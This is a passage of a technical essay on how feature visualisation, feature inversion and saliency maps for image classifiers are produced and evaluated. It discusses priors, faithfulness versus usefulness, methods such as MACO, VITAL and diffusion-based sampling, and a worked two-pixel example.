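# Feature visualisation of image classifiers: how it is evaluated and whether it yields practical understanding

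## What are these methods, and what would it mean for one to be right?

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying neural networks that recognise images. A researcher picks one small part of a network and has a computer generate an image that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. The image serves as evidence of what the part detects. Two related techniques, feature inversion and saliency mapping, also turn a network's internal workings into pictures. All three belong to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Researchers need these pictures because training produces an image classifier's rules as millions of numbers, and a person learns almost nothing by reading those numbers directly.

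### Classifiers, layers and units

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "volcano". The hidden layers between input and output each contain many simple calculating elements, called units. In a typical network, a unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces any negative result with zero. The final number is the unit's activation for that image, and a unit "fires" when its activation is high. During training, an algorithm uses labelled photographs to adjust the weights, a little at a time, so that the correct class gets a higher probability. This procedure does not specify what a hidden unit should detect.

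The photographs usually come from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that has been standard since 2012, which has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. The organisers gathered candidate images from search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the right thing. They included 120 dog breeds as classes to test fine distinctions. Telling breeds apart takes sensitivity to snouts, ears and fur, and networks trained on ImageNet develop many units for such features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in Inception V1, a much-studied network also known as GoogLeNet. The unit fires for dog heads whichever way they face, and it takes input from earlier units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. It will serve as the example here.

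Inception V1 is a convolutional network, so each of its detectors applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The resulting grid of activations is called a channel, and "unit" in this literature usually means a whole channel. The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels wide, and processes the sequence of patches as a language model processes words. Any patch can exchange information with any other from the first layer on, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours, whereas a convolutional network has this built in. Convolutional networks still dominated the field in 2020, but *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) describes large models built on the vision transformer as the dominant paradigm.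 Much of the classic evidence on feature visualisation therefore concerns an architecture that is no longer dominant.

### Three kinds of picture

To learn what the dog-head unit responds to in general, a researcher would use feature visualisation. The computer starts from random noise and repeatedly nudges every pixel in whichever direction raises the unit's activation. For this unit, Olah and colleagues obtained an image with impossible geometry that was still very informative about what the unit responds to.

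Feature inversion shows what information about a particular photograph is still available at a given layer. For a photograph of a beagle on a striped sofa, the method records the activations of every unit in the layer, then searches for an image that reproduces them. If the rebuilt image contains a recognisable beagle and a grey smear where the stripes were, the layer has retained the dog and discarded the stripes. Inversion does not show what the dog-head unit in that layer responds to on its own.

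A saliency map has a narrower purpose. It is meant to show which pixels of a particular photograph mattered to a particular output. For the output "beagle", one would expect the heatmap to highlight the muzzle and ears. If it highlighted the sofa, that would suggest the classifier had learned to associate beagles with furniture. The literature also calls this method attribution. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that set the pattern for much later work, notes that some authors have called it "feature visualization", so the term may have this meaning in older papers.

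An exemplar, a real photograph from a dataset that fires the unit strongly, is a much simpler kind of evidence than any of these. Researchers usually show the top nine. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out two weaknesses. If an exemplar shows a bird on a branch, the viewer can't tell whether the unit fires for the bird or the branch. The top nine may also all show the same kind of thing even though the unit fires for several; a face unit in one network fired for lions as well as people. A synthetic image helps with the first problem because its contents were generated to raise the activation. It helps less with the second because the procedure tends to produce much the same extreme image each time.

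### Faithfulness and usefulness

An explanation can be "right" in two senses. It is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the network computes, and useful to the extent that it improves a person's performance on a stated task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, separate the two with an extreme case. A classifier's full set of parameters would be a complete and true explanation that no one could read, while a simple rule of thumb would be easy for people to understand but might mislead them.

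Pictures fail in both of these ways. Nguyen and colleagues generated an image for a classifier's "bell pepper" output, without building in any preference for natural-looking images. The image activated the unit strongly and the network classified it as a bell pepper, but to people it looked like coloured noise. It accurately shows something the unit responds to, but it doesn't help anyone understand what the unit is for.

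Unit 143 in an early-middle layer of Inception V1 shows the opposite failure. The basic synthetic image has a pair of eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* also generated several images at once, with a penalty for resembling one another. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, so fur texture was a better description. The exemplars supported this description, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

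Suppose someone who believes the dog-head story is tested on which of two photographs, a terrier or a lorry, fires unit 143. They will correctly pick the terrier, and they will be correct for any similar pair. The basic image has helped them with this task while giving them a false belief, which only a case like the spoon would expose. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, argue that a useful explanation has to be faithful as well as intelligible. That seems correct for someone who will later encounter cases like the spoon, but a person can pass an easy enough test with an explanation that isn't faithful.

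Both standards differ from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes this distinction for text, following Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), and it also applies to images. When Colin and colleagues (2026) asked people to interpret features from six vision transformers, participants felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, but they did worse on that model than on any other when they had to point to where its features fired.

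A 2021 study by Colin and colleagues tested whether faithful saliency maps also tend to be useful. Participants studied images with the classifier's answers and the maps, then predicted its answers on new images shown without maps. The usefulness score was their accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the maps didn't help. Across 1,150 participants and three scenarios, none of the standard faithfulness measures appeared to predict when a method would help.

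### The missing answer key

It is hard to judge whether a picture is faithful to a hidden unit because nobody knows what the unit detects. Researchers can compute the unit's activation for any image, but they have no correct description, in terms a person can understand, to check the picture against. The training labels record which photographs show beagles, but not whether unit 143 detects fur.

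Even in the output layer, where each unit has a class name, the name records what the trainers wanted the unit to detect, which can differ from what activates it. One of the classifiers in the 2021 usefulness study separated huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass, so "husky" would be a poor description of what activates its husky unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) nonetheless uses output units as cases where the true function is known.

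Even when the correct description of a unit is known, a scoring method can give a wrong description a perfect score, as Oikarinen and colleagues show with an invented "pets" unit. Their six photographs show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit fires for the first three. A method that checks only whether the description fits the photographs that fire the unit gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". A method that checks only whether the photographs that fit the description fire the unit gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat". Dividing the number of photographs that meet both conditions by the number that meet at least one penalises both errors, and gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal". Of the 18 scoring methods they examined, only five reliably caught both descriptions that were too broad and descriptions that were too narrow. Looking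 at a unit's top exemplars, probably the most common check, catches only descriptions that are too narrow.

Researchers tend to rely on their own sense of what looks clear when they have no known correct answer to check a visualisation against. An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems observes that developers of feature visualisation kept the adjustments that made images more intelligible and dropped the rest. This is a reasonable way to explore, but it means that intelligible images cannot confirm that the units detect intelligible things.

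Showing that a picture is wrong is easier than showing that it is right, and sometimes doesn't require knowing the correct answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a test from saliency research that replaces the network's weights with random numbers and runs the method again. If the output stays the same, it cannot have depended on anything the network learned. A method that passes has met only a minimal requirement. Testers can also deliberately train a fault into a network, so that they know at least one thing an explanation should reveal.

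### Units with more than one meaning

Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things and would need more than one label. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in Inception V1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They found no subtle shape common to the three. The synthetic images for the unit contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny bonnets. A single image used to represent such a unit, whether synthetic or real, may show the cats and omit the cars.

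In one layer of Inception V1, Olah and colleagues found a dedicated car detector that responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs, so those units respond to cars too. The researchers call this superposition. They suggest that it saves units and that later layers can still recover whether a car or a dog was present, as long as the two seldom appear together. This is possible because a layer of *n* units has only *n* perfectly independent directions but far more nearly independent ones. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) still calls superposition one leading explanation of polysemantic units, and the evidence supports little more than that.

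The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to copy a layer's activations by way of a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given image. In the form that *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the layer's activations, ĥ the copy and z the long list. The first term punishes a bad copy, and the second charges for every entry in use, at a price set by λ. Colin and colleagues' 2026 study used a variant that simply keeps the 38 largest entries, out of 7,680 for most of its models. Each entry then takes the place of a unit, and a researcher can visualise it or collect exemplars for it in the same way. The hope is that each stands for one thing. These features arrive without an answer key too, and *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*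 warns that top exemplars may fail to explain a feature that depends on evidence scattered across the image.

### Levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted the available tests into three levels, and later papers still use its terms.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users as they do their real work, for example by comparing doctors' diagnoses with and without it. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the explanation should also be compared with one produced by a human expert. This type of evaluation provides the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive.

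Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They may predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what would have to change for the output to be different. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, applied this design to hidden units by showing participants images that activate a unit and asking which of two new photographs would also activate it. They note that no absolute measure of an explanation's quality exists, so these scores can be interpreted only against a baseline from the same study. Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a task in which people pick the better of two explanations, but this measures little besides plausibility.

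Functionally-grounded evaluation computes a proxy instead of testing with people. It takes little time or money and is easy to repeat, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once human experiments have validated the proxy. For saliency maps, the 2021 usefulness study found no link between proxy scores and usefulness to people. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) associates human-grounded tests with usefulness and functionally-grounded tests with accuracy about the model. This pairing is convenient but imprecise, since one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's own proxies, sparsity, concerns how readable a model is.

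Few papers on explainable AI include a study with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. Only 253 used phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, 0.7% of all the papers, had run a human study. The search will have missed studies described in other words, but Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the figure at 7%.

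Olah and colleagues object to the usual choice between benchmarks and user studies for a different reason. They argue that both tend to test whether a method is useful, when they should test whether it yields true statements about the network. They would rather study a network as biologists study an organism, making claims about a few units at a time that are precise enough to be proved wrong. For example, a claim could predict what will change when someone edits a particular weight.

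## How is a feature visualisation made, and how much of it comes from the method?

A feature visualisation reflects both the unit's weights and the rules that researchers add to make the image recognisable. A viewer can't tell from the image which of the two produced a given detail, such as a whisker or a patch of grass, so whether the image supports a true claim about the unit depends on how the computer generated it.

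### Climbing the gradient

The underlying method, activation maximisation, is an optimisation problem. If a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, the aim is to find

x* = argmax a(x)

which means the image x that makes a(x) as large as possible. Nguyen and colleagues, whose 2019 survey collects the standard formulas, credit this formulation to Erhan, Bengio and others. No formula gives the answer directly, so the computer approaches it in small steps. It starts with an image of random noise and runs the network on it to get the unit's activation. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate, for each pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. These sensitivities together form the gradient, ∂a/∂x. The computer adds a small multiple ε of the gradient to the image and repeats the process:

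xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂a/∂xₜ

The method uses the same backward calculation as training, but it changes the image's pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps per image.

The result depends on which number a(x) stands for. A class has both a raw score and a probability, which the network calculates by weighing that score against the scores of all the other classes. Often the easiest way to raise the probability is to make the other classes less likely, without adding any evidence for the class itself. *Feature Visualization* reports better-looking images from maximising raw scores. But the 2019 survey points out that an image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" will probably also give a high score to "impala", a similar antelope, so it may show nothing distinctive about hartebeests.

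On its own, the procedure produces unrecognisable noise, as with the "bell pepper" image. One reason is the number of pixels. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values, and if each shifts imperceptibly in the direction that raises the unit's activation, the combined increase is large. Training does not prevent this, because the network learned only from photographs and never had to respond sensibly to patterns that no camera produces. The architecture also contributes. Many convolutional networks shrink their grids between layers by skipping positions or merging neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient during the backward calculation. *Feature Visualization* connects the noise with adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, but says its causes are not fully understood.

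### Smoothness, jitter and a change of coordinates

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x) that is large for images unlike photographs:

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

Any such built-in preference is called a prior. The simplest priors reduce noise directly. One penalises extreme pixel values, and another, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Some researchers instead blur the image slightly at every step, which has much the same effect. All of these also suppress real edges, because an edge is a sharp difference between neighbouring pixels.

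Jitter instead shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after a small movement can build up. Fine-grained noise usually depends on exact pixel positions, so it tends to disappear. *Feature Visualization* shifted images by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to five degrees and rescaled them by up to 5%. *SALVE* (2025) still uses this older approach, combining penalties on large pixel values and total variation with random transformations, and applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

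The main technical advance in *Feature Visualization* was to change the coordinates in which the computer takes its steps. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, as do the red, green and blue values within a pixel. *Feature Visualization* therefore describes an image by its Fourier spectrum, a set of waves of different frequencies that add up to the image, and rescales the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy. It also recombines the colours to remove the correlations measured in the training set. A step in these coordinates changes broad shapes more readily than fine detail. The resulting images looked better and took shape sooner. The article leaves open whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior, favouring some images over others.

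### A network that draws the image

A prior can also be learned from photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, trained a generator, a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. Their method is known as DGN-AM. The generator learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations they caused in one layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier. A further network learned to distinguish its output from real photographs, and the generator learned to fool it. To visualise a unit, the computer adjusts the code h and leaves the drawing to the generator G:

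h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖]

The search can find only images that the generator can produce. The resulting images were by far the most realistic feature visualisations of their time, showing whole objects in natural colours where earlier methods had produced scattered fragments.

In the 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the images looked realistic because of the generator rather than what the classifier had learned. They trained three new classifiers on 2,000 classes each. Half were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and half were the same classes with altered photographs. For one classifier they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. The generator had learned only from normal photographs, but its images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and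 washed-out detail, while its images for the ordinary classes mostly looked normal.

That is good evidence that the generator can express a property shared by every training image of a class, but much weaker evidence about any particular object in a particular image. The same paper argues that if a synthetic image for a lawn-mower unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns might draw grass around any mower, whatever the unit responds to.

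### Classifier, prior and noise

The 2019 survey gives a general formula that makes this problem easier to see. It treats activation maximisation as a way of drawing images at random from a probability distribution. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x occurring naturally, and p(y|x) the network's probability for the chosen unit or class y. Each step is then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂log p(y|xₜ)/∂xₜ + ε₂ ∂log p(xₜ)/∂xₜ + N(0, ε₃²)

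The ε₁ term moves the image towards whatever the network associates with y. The ε₂ term moves it towards images that are more likely in general, and the last term adds random noise so that repeated runs give different results.

Most methods so far correspond to particular settings of (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃). With (1, 0, 0) there is no prior, so every image counts as equally likely and the result is noise. Penalising large pixel values corresponds to (1, λ, 0) with a bell-curve prior in which the pixels vary independently. DGN-AM corresponds to (1, 1, 0), with the code h in place of the image. Nguyen and colleagues describe a successor that added noise and a learned prior over codes, which gave more varied images.

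Only the ε₁ term involves the network under study, so the ε₂ term would be the same for any unit in any network. The survey therefore ends by warning that a powerful prior may be more likely to mislead, because a visible pattern could come from the prior, the network or both.

### Two pixels

The smallest possible example shows how this happens. Suppose an image has two pixels, left and right, and a unit that responds only to the left one. Its weights are w = (1, 0) and its activation is w·x, the brightness of the left pixel. For the prior, take a bell-curve distribution with covariance matrix S, which records how the pixels vary together in natural images. The penalty is then ½x′S⁻¹x, and the task is to maximise

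w·x − ½x′S⁻¹x

Setting the gradient w − S⁻¹x to zero gives x = Sw.

If the pixels vary independently, S is the identity matrix and the visualisation is (1, 0). The left pixel is bright and the right one is blank, which describes the unit correctly. If the two pixels instead have a correlation of 0.9 in natural images, S has 1s on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and the visualisation becomes (1, 0.9). The right pixel is now almost as bright as the left, although it has no effect on the unit.

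Brightening the right pixel lowers the penalty but leaves the unit's activation at 1. Under the correlated prior, the penalty is 2.63 for (1, 0) and only 0.5 for (1, 0.9), because a bright left pixel beside a dark right one is rare. If the left pixel stands for a mower and the right one for the lawn, the grass appears because mowers without grass are unusual.

A different unit with weights (1, 0.9), visualised with the independent prior, would produce the same image. Someone shown (1, 0.9) therefore can't tell whether the unit responds to grass. In this example they could recover the weights by calculating S⁻¹x, but nobody has a comparable formula for a deep network with a learned prior. They could still blank out the right pixel and measure the activation again. The original unit's activation would stay at 1, which would show that it doesn't respond to grass.

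The example also helps answer whether a change of coordinates acts as a prior. Suppose x = Az, where AA′ = S, and the search takes plain gradient steps in z. Each step then moves the image in the direction Sw, even without a penalty. A unit that responds only to red would get an image with some green and blue in it, because the three colours vary together in photographs. With enough steps, the search might still reach the same maximum as before, but researchers stop it much earlier.

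*Feature Visualization* arranges the methods on a spectrum from no prior, through smoothness and learned priors, to real photographs. Synthetic images have an advantage over exemplars because they leave out things that merely accompany the cause of an activation. The closer a method is to the photographic end, the more of this advantage it loses.

### Borrowing statistics from real images

The 2017 method stopped working on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and averaged the images' frequency spectra. The images had far more fine-grained content than ImageNet photographs, unlike those from older networks such as VGG. Adding more random transformations didn't help.

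Their method, MACO, prevents the fine grain. Every wave in an image's Fourier spectrum has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO sets the magnitudes to their average over natural images and adjusts only the phases. This is a fairly weak prior, because fixing the magnitudes determines how strongly pixels a given distance apart resemble each other on average but adds no information about mowers and lawns.

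Fel and colleagues tested MACO with 174 online participants. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy they thought would activate a class unit more. Those who had first seen MACO images of the unit did better than those who had seen images from the 2017 method. The 2017 images gave no significant improvement over seeing no visualisation.

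The same paper found that, within both MACO and the 2017 method, the more natural images activated the unit less. In a variant of the vision transformer, MACO's images reached an average class score of 5.1. Without the random crops and added noise that MACO applies at each step, the score rose to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs of the class, from 618 to 707 on the paper's distance measure. The 2017 method's score rose from 3.2 to 12.4 when the transformations were removed. Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain anything, and that an image may need to look unnatural to reveal a misleading cue the network has learned.

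*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximising a unit's activation. It collects about 50 reference images, which are random photographs of the class for a class unit, and the photograph patches that activate the unit most for a hidden unit. It then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references. For each channel, it sorts the activations from every position in the synthetic image and in the references, and reduces the squared differences between the two sorted lists. Repeated patterns disappear, because an image covered in dog eyes has too many high activations in the eye channel. Sorting also discards information about position, which may be why complex objects such as ambulances come out badly arranged.

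Results for class units in ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, show that the images are much easier to recognise. CLIP is a separate model trained to match images with text. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses feature statistics.

| Images | Correctly classified by ResNet50 | Correctly classified by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
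| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| 2017 Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |

For one vision transformer, CLIP recognised VITAL's images slightly more often than real photographs (68.2% against 64.8%).

In a study with 58 participants, VITAL also did best on all three tasks. People rated how well an image matched a class name, rated how well an image for a hidden unit matched that unit's reference patches, and described an image in their own words. The free descriptions are the most informative because the task gave no hint of the answer. A language model scored their similarity to the class name, and VITAL's median was more than 0.2 above the other methods'. The task with reference patches favours VITAL, since the method builds its images to share the statistics of those patches. In a second study, 42 people chose between options, as in the MACO experiment. For hidden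 units they were correct 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the 2017 method. This study covered only nine hidden units, and all three scores were so high that they left little room for a difference.

A further experiment gives some idea of how much VITAL's visualisations depend on the reference images. Görgün and colleagues contaminated the references for class units with 5, 10 and then 20 images from other classes. CLIP's accuracy on the resulting visualisations fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%. The network under study was the same throughout, so the references alone caused the decline. That network still classified more than 99% of the visualisations correctly, so its accuracy would not have revealed the contamination.

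VITAL does include a safeguard against irrelevant content. For hidden units, it weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the target unit, so that grass behind a bird should drop out of the image for a beak detector. The estimate comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique also used for saliency maps, and is only as reliable as that method. By default, VITAL does not apply this weighting to class units. When Görgün and colleagues applied it to "agaric", a type of mushroom, the image concentrated on the cap. They concluded that the network classifies agarics by the cap and the colour of the spore print. If so, the stem in the default image is a real counterpart of the right-hand pixel. Görgün and colleagues describe the choice of whether to use the weighting as a trade-off between an image that people find easier to interpret and one that is faithful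 to the network's reasoning.

### Sampling from a diffusion model

The strongest priors now come from diffusion models, which generate realistic images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. *Diffexplainer* (2024) adjusts the numerical representation of a text prompt until the resulting images activate the chosen unit, and *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a prompt made of actual words, using the image generator Stable Diffusion. Both can produce only what a prompt can specify, so they suit named classes better than hidden features that have no name. In *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025), Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues use a diffusion model to turn the output of individual transformer components into images, and warn that it can introduce artefacts. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies activation maximisation to features inside a diffusion model.

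Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, dispense with the prompt. They begin by pointing out that any penalty is a prior in disguise, since subtracting λR(x) is equivalent to assuming that natural images have probability proportional to exp(−λR(x)). They also object to showing a single maximum, which can be very unlike the images that typically activate a feature. Instead they draw samples from

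q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how strongly activation counts. Of all the distributions with a given average activation, this one stays closest to p. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, runs a diffusion model as usual. At each step it predicts the finished image, calculates how to raise the feature's activation on that prediction, and nudges the process in that direction.

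For the two-pixel unit, this distribution can be worked out exactly. With the same bell-curve prior and s(x) = w·x, the exponent of q is βw·x − ½x′S⁻¹x. Completing the square shows that q is another bell curve with the same covariance S and mean βSw. At β = 1 the average sample is (1, 0.9), the same image as before. The right-hand pixel remains even when samples are drawn from a principled distribution, because it comes from the prior used to make the images realistic.

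Zhou and colleagues would not count this as a failure, because they define faithfulness as high average activation, and (1, 0.9) activates the unit exactly as much as (1, 0). By that definition, an image can be perfectly faithful even if half of its content is irrelevant to the unit. Such an image describes the natural images that activate the unit, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't describe what the unit computes. Samples have one advantage over a single maximum, which is that they vary. Given many samples and the activation of each, someone could work out that the right-hand pixel makes no difference when the left one is held constant.

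The main test used 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a recent image model, extracted with a variant of a sparse autoencoder. Six raters, four people and two AI models, saw four images per feature from each method, without activation values. They described what the images had in common and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4. The four people's scores average 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for Diffexplainer. (The paper's averages, 2.92, 1.92 and 1.95, leave out the fourth person.) Both AI models also put EnergyDPS first. The people disagreed widely about how much better it was. One scored it 2.90 against 2.77 for MACO, and another scored it 3.57 against 1.02. The methods reached similar activations, so EnergyDPS didn't gain clarity by activating the features less. But the study measured only plausibility, because the raters judged whether the images had a clear common theme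 and nobody checked whether that theme was what the feature detects.

Two other experiments in the paper suggest that the distinction matters. In the first, the sampler also had to match a text description of a great white shark underwater. As the match became closer, the images' content changed greatly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different images can therefore produce similar activations, so something other than the feature must determine which image is generated. In the second, Zhou and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on faces. An automatic score for image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, although the features were the same. They conclude that the images should be interpreted relative to the chosen prior, and acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that the model uses but that looks unnatural.

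### Why comparisons between networks are unfair

Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons in their 2019 survey why it is difficult to use visualisations to judge which of two networks has clearer features. A prior may suit one network better than another, and different architectures often need different settings to produce good images.

DGN-AM illustrates the problem with priors. Its generator was trained on CaffeNet's activations and produced its best images for CaffeNet. The images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, which resembles CaffeNet even less. The ResNet was also the most accurate of the three networks, so its worse images probably don't mean that it had learned the poorest features. The 2016 paper suggests that the generator may not have suited the other networks, or that their depth may have interfered with the gradient.

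VITAL's settings include a weight for each block of layers in its matching score. The final block has a weight of 100 in DenseNet121, 1 in ResNet50 and 0.1 in one of the vision transformers. MACO has far fewer settings, but its results have varied widely between papers. Fel and colleagues ran it on one version of ResNet at 512 pixels, and six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the images. Görgün and colleagues ran it on another version, and the network under study recognised only 29% of the images generated from it at 224 pixels and 2% at 1,024 pixels.

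In the two-pixel case, suppose two networks contain the identical unit, w = (1, 0), but one needs a stronger prior before its images are recognisable. The researcher gets (1, 0) from one network and (1, 0.9) from the other, and reports a difference between the units that doesn't exist. Using the same settings for both wouldn't be fair either, because settings that suit one network may produce only noise from the other. Tuning each network separately until its images look good, the method used in the 2016 paper, doesn't help, because the comparison then depends partly on how much the researcher tuned each network. In the 2023 study, participants found the vision transformer significantly harder to interpret than either convolutional network. This result may reflect the transformer's features, or only that MACO suits convolutional networks better.

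## What does rebuilding an image from a network's activations show?

Feature inversion starts from a photograph instead of a unit, and tries to rebuild it from the activations it caused in one layer. The result can be compared with the photograph, a check that feature visualisation lacks, but the two should match only if the layer has kept all the information in the photograph. If the layer has discarded colour, for example, the activations don't determine the reconstruction's colours, yet every pixel must have one. Each inversion method fills such gaps in its own way, and a viewer has to know how before drawing conclusions about the layer.

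### Searching for an image that matches

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treated inversion as a search. If Φ(x) stands for a layer's activations on image x, and Φ₀ for the activations recorded from the original photograph, the aim is to find

x* = argmin ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

which means the image that makes the whole expression as small as possible. The first term is the squared distance between the two sets of activations. R(x) is the same kind of penalty as in activation maximisation, here on extreme pixel values and total variation, and λ is its weight. The search again starts from random noise and follows the gradient.

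Researchers reconstructed photographs from the activations of different layers in a version of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Reconstructions from the first few layers were nearly identical to the photographs, and those from the later convolutional layers were fuzzier but still photographic. The fully connected layers, whose units take input from the whole image, produced collages of parts that resembled those in the original. For example, the reconstruction of a flamingo showed several flamingos of different sizes in different places.

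Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how far the reconstruction's activations were from the target, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two test photographs. The error was 10.0% for the first convolutional layer, 25.7% for the fifth and only 8.5% for the last layer, although the images from that layer looked least like the originals. A low error doesn't mean that the layer retained much about the image, because the error measures how closely the search matched the target activations, and many different images can produce nearly the same 1,000 class scores.

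With a smoothness penalty a hundred times weaker, the error at the last layer fell further, to 5.3%. But Mahendran and Vedaldi report that a much weaker penalty produces images that barely resemble photographs. They chose the penalty's strength partly by eye, because they wanted images meaningful to a viewer. Their flamingos were therefore selected for their looks from the images that produce nearly the same activations in the network.

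### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a decoder, a second network that turns activations into an image in one pass. They trained a separate decoder for each layer on ImageNet photographs, minimising the squared difference between the decoder's pixels and the original's. Under this rule the best possible output is

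f(φ) = E[x | Φ(x) = φ]

the average of all natural images that produce the activations φ, weighted by how common they are. The output is sharp where those images agree and blurred where they differ. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) blames this averaging for the decoder's over-smoothed results, but for interpretability the blur is informative, since it shows roughly what the layer leaves open.

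Dosovitskiy and Brox studied almost the same network as Mahendran and Vedaldi but reached a different conclusion about its last layers. Their reconstruction error doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Yet even from the final class scores, their decoder recovered the colours and rough positions of large objects, which Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had lost.

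In one test, a photograph of a red apple was recoloured green and blue, and the decoder recovered the altered colours from the class scores. A decoder that had only learned that apples are red could not have done this, so the scores must carry information about colour. Most of the information was in the small scores of classes outside the top five. The search for an image with matching activations may have missed the colour because it accepts any near match, and colour could affect the scores by less than the remaining mismatch. Colour missing from a rebuilt image is therefore weak evidence that the layer discarded it.

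A colour that does appear can be just as misleading, because the decoder may have filled it in. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained decoders on older, hand-designed image descriptions computed from greyscale photographs. These descriptions contain no colour, but the decoders coloured sky, sea, grass and trees, often correctly. They left some people grey and occasionally produced the wrong colour. The apple is better evidence because the decoder would not have filled in its colour by default.

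### A layer that keeps only a sum

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a layer outputs only x₁ + x₂. The original image is (1, 0), so the output is 1. Every image whose pixels add up to 1 produces the same output, including (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2).

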